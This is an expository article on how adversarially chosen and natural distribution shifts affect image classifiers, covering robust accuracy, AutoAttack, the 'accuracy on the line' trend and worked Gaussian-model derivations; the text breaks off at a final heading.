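# Accuracy under distribution shifts chosen against a classifier, and whether clean accuracy predicts it

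## What are clean accuracy, distribution shift and robustness?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or tissue samples into tumour and healthy. Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and their makers usually judge them by the share of new examples they label correctly. Robustness concerns what happens to that share when the inputs change. Some changes are accidental, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. Others are made by someone who has studied the classifier and wants it to fail, and these can cause far more errors while being too small for a person to notice.

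A classifier's input x is a list of numbers. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a photograph from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, has 150,528 at the usual resolution. The classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, +1 and −1, one score is enough, and the simplest way to compute it is a weighted sum. A linear classifier has a list θ of weights, one for each input number, and outputs sign(θ·x), where θ·x means θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … and "sign" keeps only whether the total is positive or negative. Neural networks replace the sum with many layers of computation. Theorists like the linear case because they can work out everything about it by hand.

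The examples come from a data distribution, which gives the probability of each possible pair of input and label. Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs, so researchers collect a sample, train on part of it and hold the rest back for testing. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test examples, drawn from the training distribution, that a classifier labels correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50, an image network used in almost every study of this subject, has a clean accuracy of about 76% on ImageNet's 50,000 held-out photographs. With that many images, the estimate is accurate to within half a percentage point. But *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that it applies only to new samples from exactly the same distribution.

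### Accidents, noise and attacks

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of a classifier's training data and its test data. The classifier's accuracy on examples from the shifted distribution is called out-of-distribution accuracy.

Most shifts arise without regard to the model. Miller and colleagues studied several: tissue slides from a hospital with different staining and imaging, wildlife photographs from camera traps in new places, satellite images taken years after the training images. ResNet-50 faces a mild version of this in ImageNet-V2, a second set of test photographs whose collectors imitated the original procedure as closely as they could. According to *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which compares 55 networks, its accuracy falls from 75.9% to 63.3%. (That study files ImageNet-V2 under data from the same distribution,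 which a fall of more than twelve points makes hard to believe.)

Random noise causes surprisingly few classification errors. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) searched for a small change to each photograph that would make a ResNet-50 misclassify it. They found one for 94.2% of the photographs. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of those photographs, some up to ten times as large as the change they had found. Only 2.5% of those photographs were misclassified after any of the random changes.

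The changes that Sutton and colleagues searched for are examples of an adversarially chosen shift, which is a shift of limited size that somebody picks, using knowledge of a classifier (the target classifier), to lower its accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists an ordinary ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76.52%. Its accuracy is 0.0% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

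*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if it relies only on unmodified images and synthetic if somebody edits existing ones, so noise and attacks both count as synthetic. For the relation between clean accuracy and robustness, it matters more whether the person choosing the shift looks at the classifier first. ImageNet-A, for example, is a natural shift because its photographs are unmodified, but they were selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Taori and colleagues found that, among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Images selected against one network therefore need not be hard for a better one, but this result doesn't cover an attacker who starts afresh with every target.

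### How big is a change?

The size of a change to an image is usually measured with a norm. For example, an image of three grey pixels might be x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Darkening the first and third pixels by 0.03 and lightening the second by the same amount gives the change δ = (−0.03, 0.03, −0.03).

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, here 0.03.
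- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, here √(3 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.052.

If the first pixel alone had changed, the ℓ∞ norm would still be 0.03, but the ℓ2 norm would drop to 0.03. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel, while the ℓ2 norm combines the changes to all pixels.

A norm bound, written ε, is the largest change the rules permit, measured in a given norm. The most common bound in this literature is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound lets each value move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. All the values in an image can change at once, each in its own direction, so the total change to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, can have an ℓ2 length of up to (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.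 Croce and colleagues use ℓ∞ bounds of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Readers therefore need to know the norm to interpret ε.

The three grey pixels also help show why a chosen change is more effective than a random one. Suppose a linear classifier has weights θ = (1, −2, 2). The score of x is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.1, so the label is +1. The change δ above pushes every pixel in the harmful direction and moves the score by −0.03 − 0.06 − 0.06 = −0.15, down to −0.05, which flips the label. None of the other seven ways of moving each pixel up or down by 0.03 flips it, so random signs would succeed one time in eight. With thousands of pixels, a random change is much less likely to succeed because its effects on the score mostly cancel. The effects of a chosen change add up, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens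 and Szegedy, 2014) shows that the resulting movement of the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is another valid image within distance ε of x that the classifier labels wrongly. The two images may look identical to a person, like the panda pictures that illustrate *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that imperceptible changes could alter a deep network's answer. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls the practice an evasion attack and dates early instances to 1988, followed in 2004 by work on linear spam filters. An attack is "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and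 training data.

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst permitted change to each. An example counts as an error if the classifier mislabels any point within distance ε of it. Leaving an example unchanged is always permitted, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same test set. The gap between the two depends on the classifier, the norm and ε.

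Standard training uses unmodified examples only, and adjusts a network's parameters θ to make its loss L, a numerical penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, small on average. Adversarial training uses examples that an attack has modified, within a norm bound, to raise that loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested in another:

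min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change δ that most raises the loss on each example x with label y. In the outer part, the trainer chooses θ to keep the average of those worst losses low. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of examples and updating the network on the attacked versions.

Adversarial training has to use real attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and found that it misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. After adversarial training, a similar but larger network misclassified 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead made little difference, with an error rate of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise.

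### What an attack can and cannot prove

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that, under the usual norms, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Experimenters instead attack the network and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. If the attack finds an adversarial example for an input, the network is certainly not robust on that input. If the attack finds none, there may be none to find, or the attack may have been too weak. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

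*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* shows the estimate sinking. Its adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 67.0% on 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs. All the attacks on it had the same bound, 4/255:

| Attack on the same network | Surviving accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step in the direction that raises the loss | 44.5% |
| 100 smaller steps, each kept within the bound | 38.7% |
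| AutoAttack | 34.1% |

The network is the same in each row. Its true robust accuracy on those photographs is at most 34.1%, and a better attack might lower that figure further. Certification methods prove that no permitted change can flip the network's prediction on a given example. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, though it is often far below the true value.

A researcher who tests a new defence with a weak attack will overestimate its robustness, and NIST describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to address this problem. They had traced many failures to two weaknesses in the popular step-by-step attack. Its step size was fixed in advance, and when a network was very confident, the gradient used to find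 a harmful change became so small that the computer rounded it to zero. AutoAttack runs two improved versions of that attack that adjust the step size automatically, one of which also uses a new loss. It adds a third attack that looks for the smallest change that works, and a fourth, Square Attack, that needs no gradient. Each attack runs only on the examples that the earlier ones failed to break. The user has no settings to tune, so there is less room to choose ones that make a defence look stronger.

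Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than ten percentage points. They offered it as a minimal test for new defences, and it can still overestimate robustness. For one network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

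AutoAttack is still the standard test of robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard at ε = 8/255. The most robust of them has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best network without adversarial training has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

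### Plotting one accuracy against another

To see whether clean accuracy predicts some other accuracy, researchers draw each model as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and the other accuracy on the vertical. Percentages are poor axes for this. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, and going from 60% to 61% hardly dents them, yet both moves cover the same distance on the page. The probit scale stretches the ends. It passes an accuracy through Φ⁻¹, where Φ(s) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below s:

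| Accuracy | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit value | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

ResNet-50's drop from 75.9% to 63.3% on ImageNet-V2 is a drop from 0.70 to 0.34 on this scale. An accuracy of exactly 0% maps to minus infinity, so the ordinary ResNet-50 under attack can't be plotted.

R² measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is calculated by dividing the sum of the points' squared vertical distances from the line by the sum of their squared vertical distances from their average, then subtracting the result from 1. A value of 1 means that every point sits on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts no better than the average does. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.996 on the probit scale, an almost perfect linear trend. For 63 models that they trained from scratch on wildlife photographs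 and tested on new camera traps, it was 0.536, with the points much more scattered. R² measures only how well the line predicts accuracy under the shift, so it can be 1 even when those accuracies are far below the clean ones.

An R² of 0.996 means that two models with the same clean accuracy will do about equally well on the new photographs. This need not hold for other changes. *PixelDefend* (2017) contains a deliberately contrived counterexample. A CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.0% keeps 87.3% under random noise of up to 8 steps. Suppose the network must instead guess whenever a second model assigns the image a low probability. This rule applies to few clean images but nearly all noisy ones, so clean accuracy falls only to about 90.6%, while accuracy under noise falls to about 11.0%.

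The gap also appears among real networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists three from the RobustBench leaderboard with clean accuracies of 75.3%, 75.3% and 75.0% on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, their accuracies fall to 38.8%, 47.0% and 53.6%, respectively. The three differ in both architecture and training recipe, and either could explain the difference in robustness, so this comparison doesn't settle whether, in general, two models with the same clean accuracy will be equally robust.

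## Why does clean accuracy predict accuracy under many shifts?

Researchers first noticed the linear trend when they collected new versions of well-known test sets, such as ImageNet-V2. Miller and colleagues tested how far it extends. They trained more than 3,000 models independently of one another, ran more than 100,000 test evaluations, and plotted the results for each pair of distributions on the probit scale. The models ranged from modern networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example.

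| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

The kind of model mattered little. Miller and colleagues varied model size, training length and the amount of training data, down to 1% of CIFAR-10. These changes moved models along the line but almost never off it (R² = 0.99). So a half-trained network does about as well on re-collected images as an old-fashioned method with the same clean accuracy. The lines mostly run below the diagonal, which means models lose accuracy under the shift. But their ranking hardly changes, so the model with the best clean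 accuracy is probably also the best on the new data.

### Why older bounds predict no line

Before these experiments, theorists mostly described distribution shift with inequalities of the form

|clean accuracy − out-of-distribution accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions.

One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If it is 0.15, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 90% could score anywhere from 75% to 100% on the new data, and two such classifiers could differ by 25 points. The inequality gives a narrow range for accuracy on the new data only when the distance is close to zero, and the two accuracies are then nearly equal. Miller and colleagues found accuracies that were far from equal but still highly predictable.

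The inequality is correct, but it has to hold for every classifier and every shift of a given size, including the worst combination of the two. Deriving a linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy requires an assumption about how the shift and the classifier are related.

### A model that can be solved by hand

Miller and colleagues make such an assumption in a Gaussian model with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. An input x has d coordinates. Examples of class +1 scatter around a mean vector μ and examples of class −1 around −μ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The shift changes the mean and the noise:

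μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

The factor α scales the means, and γ scales the noise. Δ is a unit vector drawn uniformly at random, and β sets how far the means move in that direction. The classifiers are linear, with output sign(θ·x).

Clean accuracy comes first. A linear classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive, where y is the true label. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so y(θ·x) follows a bell curve with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ. The chance of a positive value is

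clean accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

The probit scale removes the Φ and leaves θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), which is the distance from the class mean to the classifier's decision boundary in units of noise, so probit axes suit the problem better than percentages.

For the shifted data, αμ + βΔ takes the place of μ, and γσ the place of σ. Write u = θ/‖θ‖ for the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1. Splitting the numerator in two gives

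probit accuracy after the shift = (α/γ) × probit clean accuracy + (β/(γσ)) × (u·Δ).

The first term is a line through the origin with slope α/γ, the same line for every linear classifier. A classifier can deviate from this line only through the second term, which depends on u·Δ, the overlap between the classifier's direction and the direction of the shift.

With many coordinates this overlap is tiny. Δ favours no direction, so one can rotate the axes until u points along the first of them without changing any probabilities. The overlap then behaves like Δ's first coordinate. The squares of Δ's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. A standard result about spheres adds that a coordinate exceeds z in size with probability at most 2·exp(−dz²/2). Setting that probability equal to a small number p and solving for z gives z = √(2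 ln(2/p)/d). This proves their Theorem 1, which holds with probability at least 1 − p:

|probit accuracy after the shift − (α/γ) × probit clean accuracy| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/p)/d)

To cover N classifiers at once, replace 2/p with 2N/p. Because N sits inside a logarithm and a square root, this costs little.

### The numbers in their simulation

Miller and colleagues simulated the model with d = 100,000, σ = 10^−1.5 ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and a mean μ of length 1. The line then has a slope of 0.7, so a classifier with a clean accuracy of 95% (1.645 on the probit scale) has a predicted accuracy of about 87.5% under the shift (0.7 × 1.645 ≈ 1.15).

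The random direction adds very little to this. Its coefficient, β/(γσ), is about 15.8, and a typical overlap is 1/√100,000 ≈ 0.0032, so their product is about 0.05. That moves the accuracy by about one percentage point, up or down. The theorem's 95% guarantee allows the product to be as large as 0.14 for a single classifier and 0.24 for 3,000 classifiers together.

The sideways movement is the larger part of the shift, since the means move 0.5 in the direction Δ and lose 0.3 of their length along μ. But for the 95% classifier, the loss along μ lowers accuracy by 0.49 on the probit scale, about ten times the typical effect of the sideways movement. Almost all of the sideways movement is parallel to the decision boundary, and movement in that direction can't change the classifier's predictions.

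In the simulation, two kinds of linear classifier followed the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests also followed it, although they are not linear and the theorem doesn't cover them.

Not every classifier has to fall on the line, though, and Miller and colleagues point out an easy exception. Suppose the 95% classifier answers at random half the time. Its clean accuracy drops to 72.5% and its accuracy after the shift to about 68.8%. The line predicts 66.2% at that clean accuracy, so this useless modification puts the classifier above the trend. The linear trend describes the classifiers that people get by training, not every program that could be written.

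### The premise of independence

The proof requires Δ to be independent of θ. Otherwise, we can't treat u·Δ as a random coordinate, and its magnitude could be as large as 1 instead of 0.0032. Any training method that uses only the original data satisfies this condition, as long as the direction of the shift is drawn without regard to the classifier. The condition fails when an attacker studies θ before choosing Δ.

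Training data from another source can also break the linear trend, by raising a classifier's shifted accuracy above what its clean accuracy predicts. In a second simulation, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one, and the resulting classifiers did better after the shift and worse on clean data. Among real networks, those pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the usual line, with higher accuracy on both clean and shifted data. On the wildlife photographs, such networks formed a separate trend (R² = 0.881). Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet helps with new camera traps because it shows scenes from more camera angles than the wildlife training set does. That variety would not help with satellite images, which are taken from overhead.

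The assumption that a shift moves the data in a uniformly random direction is an idealisation, and nobody has shown that re-collecting a test set does this. Miller and colleagues concede that their theory can't predict which real shifts will produce a linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy, but it does help explain some cases where there isn't one.

### When the noise changes shape

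In the model above, the noise is equally strong in every direction, but real images vary more in some directions than in others. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so photographs vary a lot in overall brightness and very little in fine checkerboard patterns. A covariance matrix Σ records how much the data vary in each direction. A linear classifier's probit accuracy is then θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ), where θᵀΣθ is the variance of the score within a class.

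*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem for this case. If the shift multiplies μ by α and Σ by γ², every linear classifier's probit accuracy is multiplied by α/γ. The classifiers then fall exactly on a line, and independence doesn't matter because the shift doesn't move μ sideways.

Adding isotropic noise, which has the same variance s² in every direction, breaks this pattern. It raises the variance of the score by s²‖θ‖², which is the factor

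1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ).

Unless Σ was originally isotropic, this factor differs between classifiers. It is largest for classifiers that rely on directions in which the data used to vary little.

Miller and colleagues simulated such a case with 500 coordinates. The variance was 1/2 in 490 of them and 1/200 in the other ten, and the shift added 1/8 to the variance of every coordinate. Suppose two classifiers each have a clean accuracy of 90%, or 1.28 on the probit scale. The first uses only the 490 high-variance coordinates, so the variance of its score grows by a quarter and its accuracy falls to about 87%. The second uses only the ten low-variance coordinates, so the variance of its score grows 26-fold and its accuracy falls to about 60%. Clean accuracy doesn't distinguish the two classifiers, even though the noise is random and was chosen without reference to either. A penalty on large weights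 helps because it discourages a classifier from relying heavily on a few low-variance coordinates.

The same thing seems to happen with photographs. When Miller and colleagues added isotropic noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the linear fit was poor, with an R² of 0.44. When they used noise of similar strength with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93 for the same models. This is good evidence that the noise's covariance matters. But it can't be the only factor, since many kinds of image corruption gave better linear fits on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

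Kim and colleagues tested the idea inside networks. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute, so they compared the class means and covariances of those features before and after a shift. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For CIFAR-10 images with and without Gaussian noise, the similarity averaged 0.69 for the means and 0.75 for the covariances.

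They then applied test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network to unlabelled images from the new distribution. One simple version recomputes the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its internal values. The similarities rose to 0.99 and 0.97, so what remained of the shift was almost entirely a change of scale. From that change they predicted a slope of 0.75, and the measured slope was 0.76. The agreement was looser when they varied how long the networks had trained (0.78 predicted, 0.84 measured), and they don't claim a full explanation. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect a theorem about linear classifiers on Gaussian data to predict the slopes for deep networks this closely.

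A dependable line can also help estimate accuracy on shifted images without labels for them, because its slope can be estimated from how much less often two models agree on shifted images than on clean ones. For CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, these accuracy estimates were off by 11.99 percentage points on average before adaptation and by 2.34 points after one form of adaptation.

### Tissue slides from another hospital

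Among the shifts that arose without any editing, Camelyon17 is the clearest case where clean accuracy fails to predict shifted accuracy. The dataset contains breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with a clean accuracy of 95% had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

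Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the spread, because it remained after each model's results were averaged over ten runs. Training on ImageNet first didn't strengthen the correlation. Heavy data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) narrowed the spread a good deal but didn't remove it.

One possible cause is that patches from the same slide are similar. A test set with thousands of near-copies holds much less independent information than one with as many distinct images. Miller and colleagues imitated this by filling a data set with altered versions of a few CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under the shift became more erratic, much more so when they did this to the test set than to the training set.

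An early version of the wildlife data had a related problem. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, and that version split the pictures at random, so frames from the same burst could end up in both the training set and the clean test set. A network can score well on such a test by memorizing an animal from a training frame taken a second earlier. Many networks had nearly the same high clean accuracy but very different accuracies at new cameras, so their points formed an almost vertical line. When clean accuracy fails as a predictor, it's worth first checking the clean test set for flaws.

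Kim and colleagues report that the R² on Camelyon17 rose from 0.33 to 0.97 after test-time adaptation. This suggests that much of the erratic behaviour came from differences in staining and imaging between hospitals, which renormalising can correct for, though near-copies in the test set may still contribute.

### A line that slopes the wrong way

On Camelyon17, the model with higher clean accuracy may or may not be more accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes conditions under which the model with higher clean accuracy tends to do worse after the shift.

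Their account starts with wrong labels in the training data. Large data sets usually contain some, and modern networks can often fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The features that determine the class point to the right label, so the model has to put weight on nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class, to reproduce a wrong one. This lowers accuracy only a little on clean test data, but can lower it a lot under a shift that changes the nuisance features.

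Their theorem for linear classifiers puts numbers on the damage. Suppose a classifier gives weight to m nuisance features, and every one of these weights has a size between τ and M. The shift adds an independent random amount, with spread s, to each of those features. On average these additions push against the weights, with a strength of g per unit of weight. The average push on the score is then at least gτm, while the random fluctuations around it grow only with √m. If the classifier gave an example a positive score of at most C, and C is smaller than gτm, the shift turns the score negative with probability at least

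1 − exp( −m(τg − C/m)² / (2s²M²) ).

With τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, g = 0.5, C = 1 and s = 1, a classifier mislabels at least 86% of such examples after the shift if it has 100 nuisance features, and at least 99% if it has 200.

More data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that clean accuracy rose as the training set grew, while accuracy after the shift fell. Both rose when all the labels were correct.

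The weak point is g, because the shift has to push against the weights this classifier has learned. A random direction would hardly do so, for the same reason that u·Δ is tiny in the Gaussian model. Sanyal and colleagues argue that exact neutrality is unlikely and that a slight push is enough, but their own simulation suggests that a stronger push may be needed. The downward trend appeared when the shift was within 45° of the most harmful direction, and it turned upward as the angle approached 90°. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is usually within a few degrees of 90°.

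Real data can shift against a classifier without an attacker, through spurious correlations. These are patterns that go with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere, and many models learn the same ones. In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, then tested networks on digits where colour was less predictive. Clean accuracy and accuracy on the shifted digits rose together when few labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were wrong.

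They repeated the test with more than 400 networks on satellite images, using a version of the data in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. They replaced about half the training labels with noise, far more than most people would tolerate in practice. The trend was negative among networks that had memorised all the noisy labels. It was positive, but weaker than with correct labels, among networks that hadn't, for instance because training stopped early. Spurious correlations without wrong labels didn't reverse the trend.

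### Does the trend depend on the choice of test data?

These examples don't establish how common such failures are outside simulations and specially built data sets. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* gave an encouraging answer in 2022.

In that comparison, error on clean data predicted error on shifted data better than any other single measure except error on other shifted data sets. Error on corrupted or adversarial images also correlated with error on shifted data, but added no significant information once clean error was known.

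*CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under disturbances whose strength varies continuously. Larger networks lost less accuracy because their clean accuracy was higher. Size itself did not appear to protect against the shifts, since among networks of one family with the same clean accuracy, size and accuracy under the shift had a correlation of −0.358.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real data sets on which accuracy under shift fell as clean accuracy rose. They argued that earlier studies could have missed this pattern by testing too narrow a selection of models. The choice of test data also matters. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a model that exploits a spurious correlation suffers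 only if the shift disturbs that correlation. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes such a model, and show that the usual linear trend then disappears. Most of the leading test sets they audited still show the trend, which they take as a sign that the shifts in those sets are too mild. That is a fair criticism of a test meant to catch spurious correlations, but it matters less to someone whose own data will shift in the same mild way.

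Evidence from harsher shifts is still limited. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes after training. It finds no strong correlation between accuracy on the worst-served group before and after the change, but this comparison uses only five training runs, too few for a firm conclusion.

A much larger study suggests that accuracy on shifted images can rise with clean accuracy overall, yet fall as clean accuracy rises on most of those images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a separate collection. Clean accuracy and accuracy on those images had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect upward line and −1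 a perfect downward one. They then searched for a subset with the lowest possible correlation and found 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total, on which it was −0.60. The upward trend must therefore have come from the remaining 16,433.

A search like this could find a downward trend by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and used another group to measure the correlation. The downward trend remained, even when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the upward trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the chosen images aren't just the hard ones. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The size of such subsets varies a lot. In PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear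 downward trend held only 250 of 3,929 images.

All the images in these experiments were unaltered and came from the ordinary test sets. But the search used a record of which models had failed on which images, so the choice of test data was no longer independent of the classifiers.

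## How much harm can a bounded shift do when it is chosen against a classifier?

In the Gaussian model, a shift in a random direction does little harm because Δ is almost perpendicular to any classifier that somebody trained without seeing it. Miller and colleagues also consider an adversary who sees the classifier first and then picks Δ, which may be any vector of length at most 1. If the target classifier has direction u = θ/‖θ‖, the adversary picks

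Δ = c·u, with c between −1 and 1.

Since u has length 1, the overlap u·Δ is now simply c, and the formula for accuracy under the shift becomes

probit accuracy after the shift = (α/γ) × probit clean accuracy + βc/(γσ).

A negative c pushes both classes towards the wrong side of the decision boundary and lowers target accuracy by β|c|/(γσ) probits (units on the probit scale). No other vector of the same length lowers it more, because the overlap between u and a vector of length |c| is never below −|c|, and equals −|c| only when the vector points exactly opposite to u.

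A random Δ of length 1 typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with the classifier, while the adversary can reach 1. An adversarial shift that uses the full budget therefore has about √d times the effect of a random shift of the same length, or 316 times in the simulation, which has 100,000 coordinates. The other parameters cancel out of this ratio. For a linear classifier with one input for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio would be 55, and for an ImageNet photograph it would be 388.

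The simulation's values give a coefficient β/(γσ) of 15.8. For the same classifier with 95% clean accuracy, scaling the means by 0.7 already lowers accuracy to 1.15 probits. Substituting values of c into the formula gives the following figures.

| c | Length of the chosen shift | Probit accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 87.5% |
| −0.03 | 0.015 | 0.68 | 75% |
| −0.073 | 0.036 | 0 | 50% |
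| −0.2 | 0.1 | −2.01 | 2% |
| −1 | 0.5 | −14.7 | practically 0% |

An adversary who uses 3% of the budget does more than nine times the damage of a typical random shift at full length. At about 7% of the budget, the classifier is no better than guessing. Beyond that it does worse than guessing, and at c = −1 it gets almost every answer wrong. The same formula covers helpful shifts. At c = +0.03, accuracy rises to 94.8%, nearly its level on clean data.

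### Short next to the noise

The noise in a single example typically has length σ√d, which is 10 here. The largest permitted shift is 0.5, a twentieth of the noise length, and the shift that reduces the target to guessing is about 1/275 of the noise length. Someone who inspected one shifted example would be very unlikely to notice the change.

A shift of length 0.5 can change a linear classifier's output more than much longer random noise does, because the output depends only on the input's component along a single direction, u. The noise is spread over 100,000 directions, and its standard deviation along any one of them is just 0.032. The adversary puts the whole shift along u, where it is 15.8 times the standard deviation of the noise.

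### The task is still easy

A classifier that points exactly along the true mean μ stays accurate under every permitted shift, so these shifts don't make the data impossible to classify well. Since μ has length 1, this classifier's clean accuracy is 1/0.032 ≈ 31.6 probits, and scaling the means by 0.7 reduces it to 22.1. An adversary that aims its entire budget at this classifier lowers it by another 15.8 probits, to 6.3, which is fewer than one error in a billion.

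When the adversary targets the 95% classifier, the data become, if anything, slightly easier to classify. The new class mean is 0.7μ − 0.5u. Because u and μ are nearly perpendicular, its length is about 0.84, compared with 0.7 after the scaling alone, so the two classes are further apart. A classifier along μ would still score 21.3 probits on the shifted data, although the target classifier gets almost every answer wrong.

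The target's weakness lies in its own direction. A clean accuracy of 95% means that u·μ = 1.645 × 0.032 ≈ 0.052, which puts u and μ at an angle of 87°. We can split the classifier's direction into two parts:

u = 0.052 μ + 0.9986 e,

where e is a unit vector perpendicular to μ. The first part does all the useful work. The second carries no information about the class, and on clean data it only adds noise. Under attack, however, it's responsible for nearly everything: 0.9986² is about 0.997, so 99.7% of the adversary's damage comes through e.

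Part of this error comes from a lack of training examples. Miller and colleagues trained their simulated classifiers on only 30 to 100 examples. They also let each classifier use only the first 50 to 3,000 coordinates, to get a range of clean accuracies, so each classifier misses most of μ. A larger sample and more coordinates would bring u closer to μ, though a classifier needs more examples to withstand the adversary than to be accurate on clean data.

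### What happens to the other classifiers

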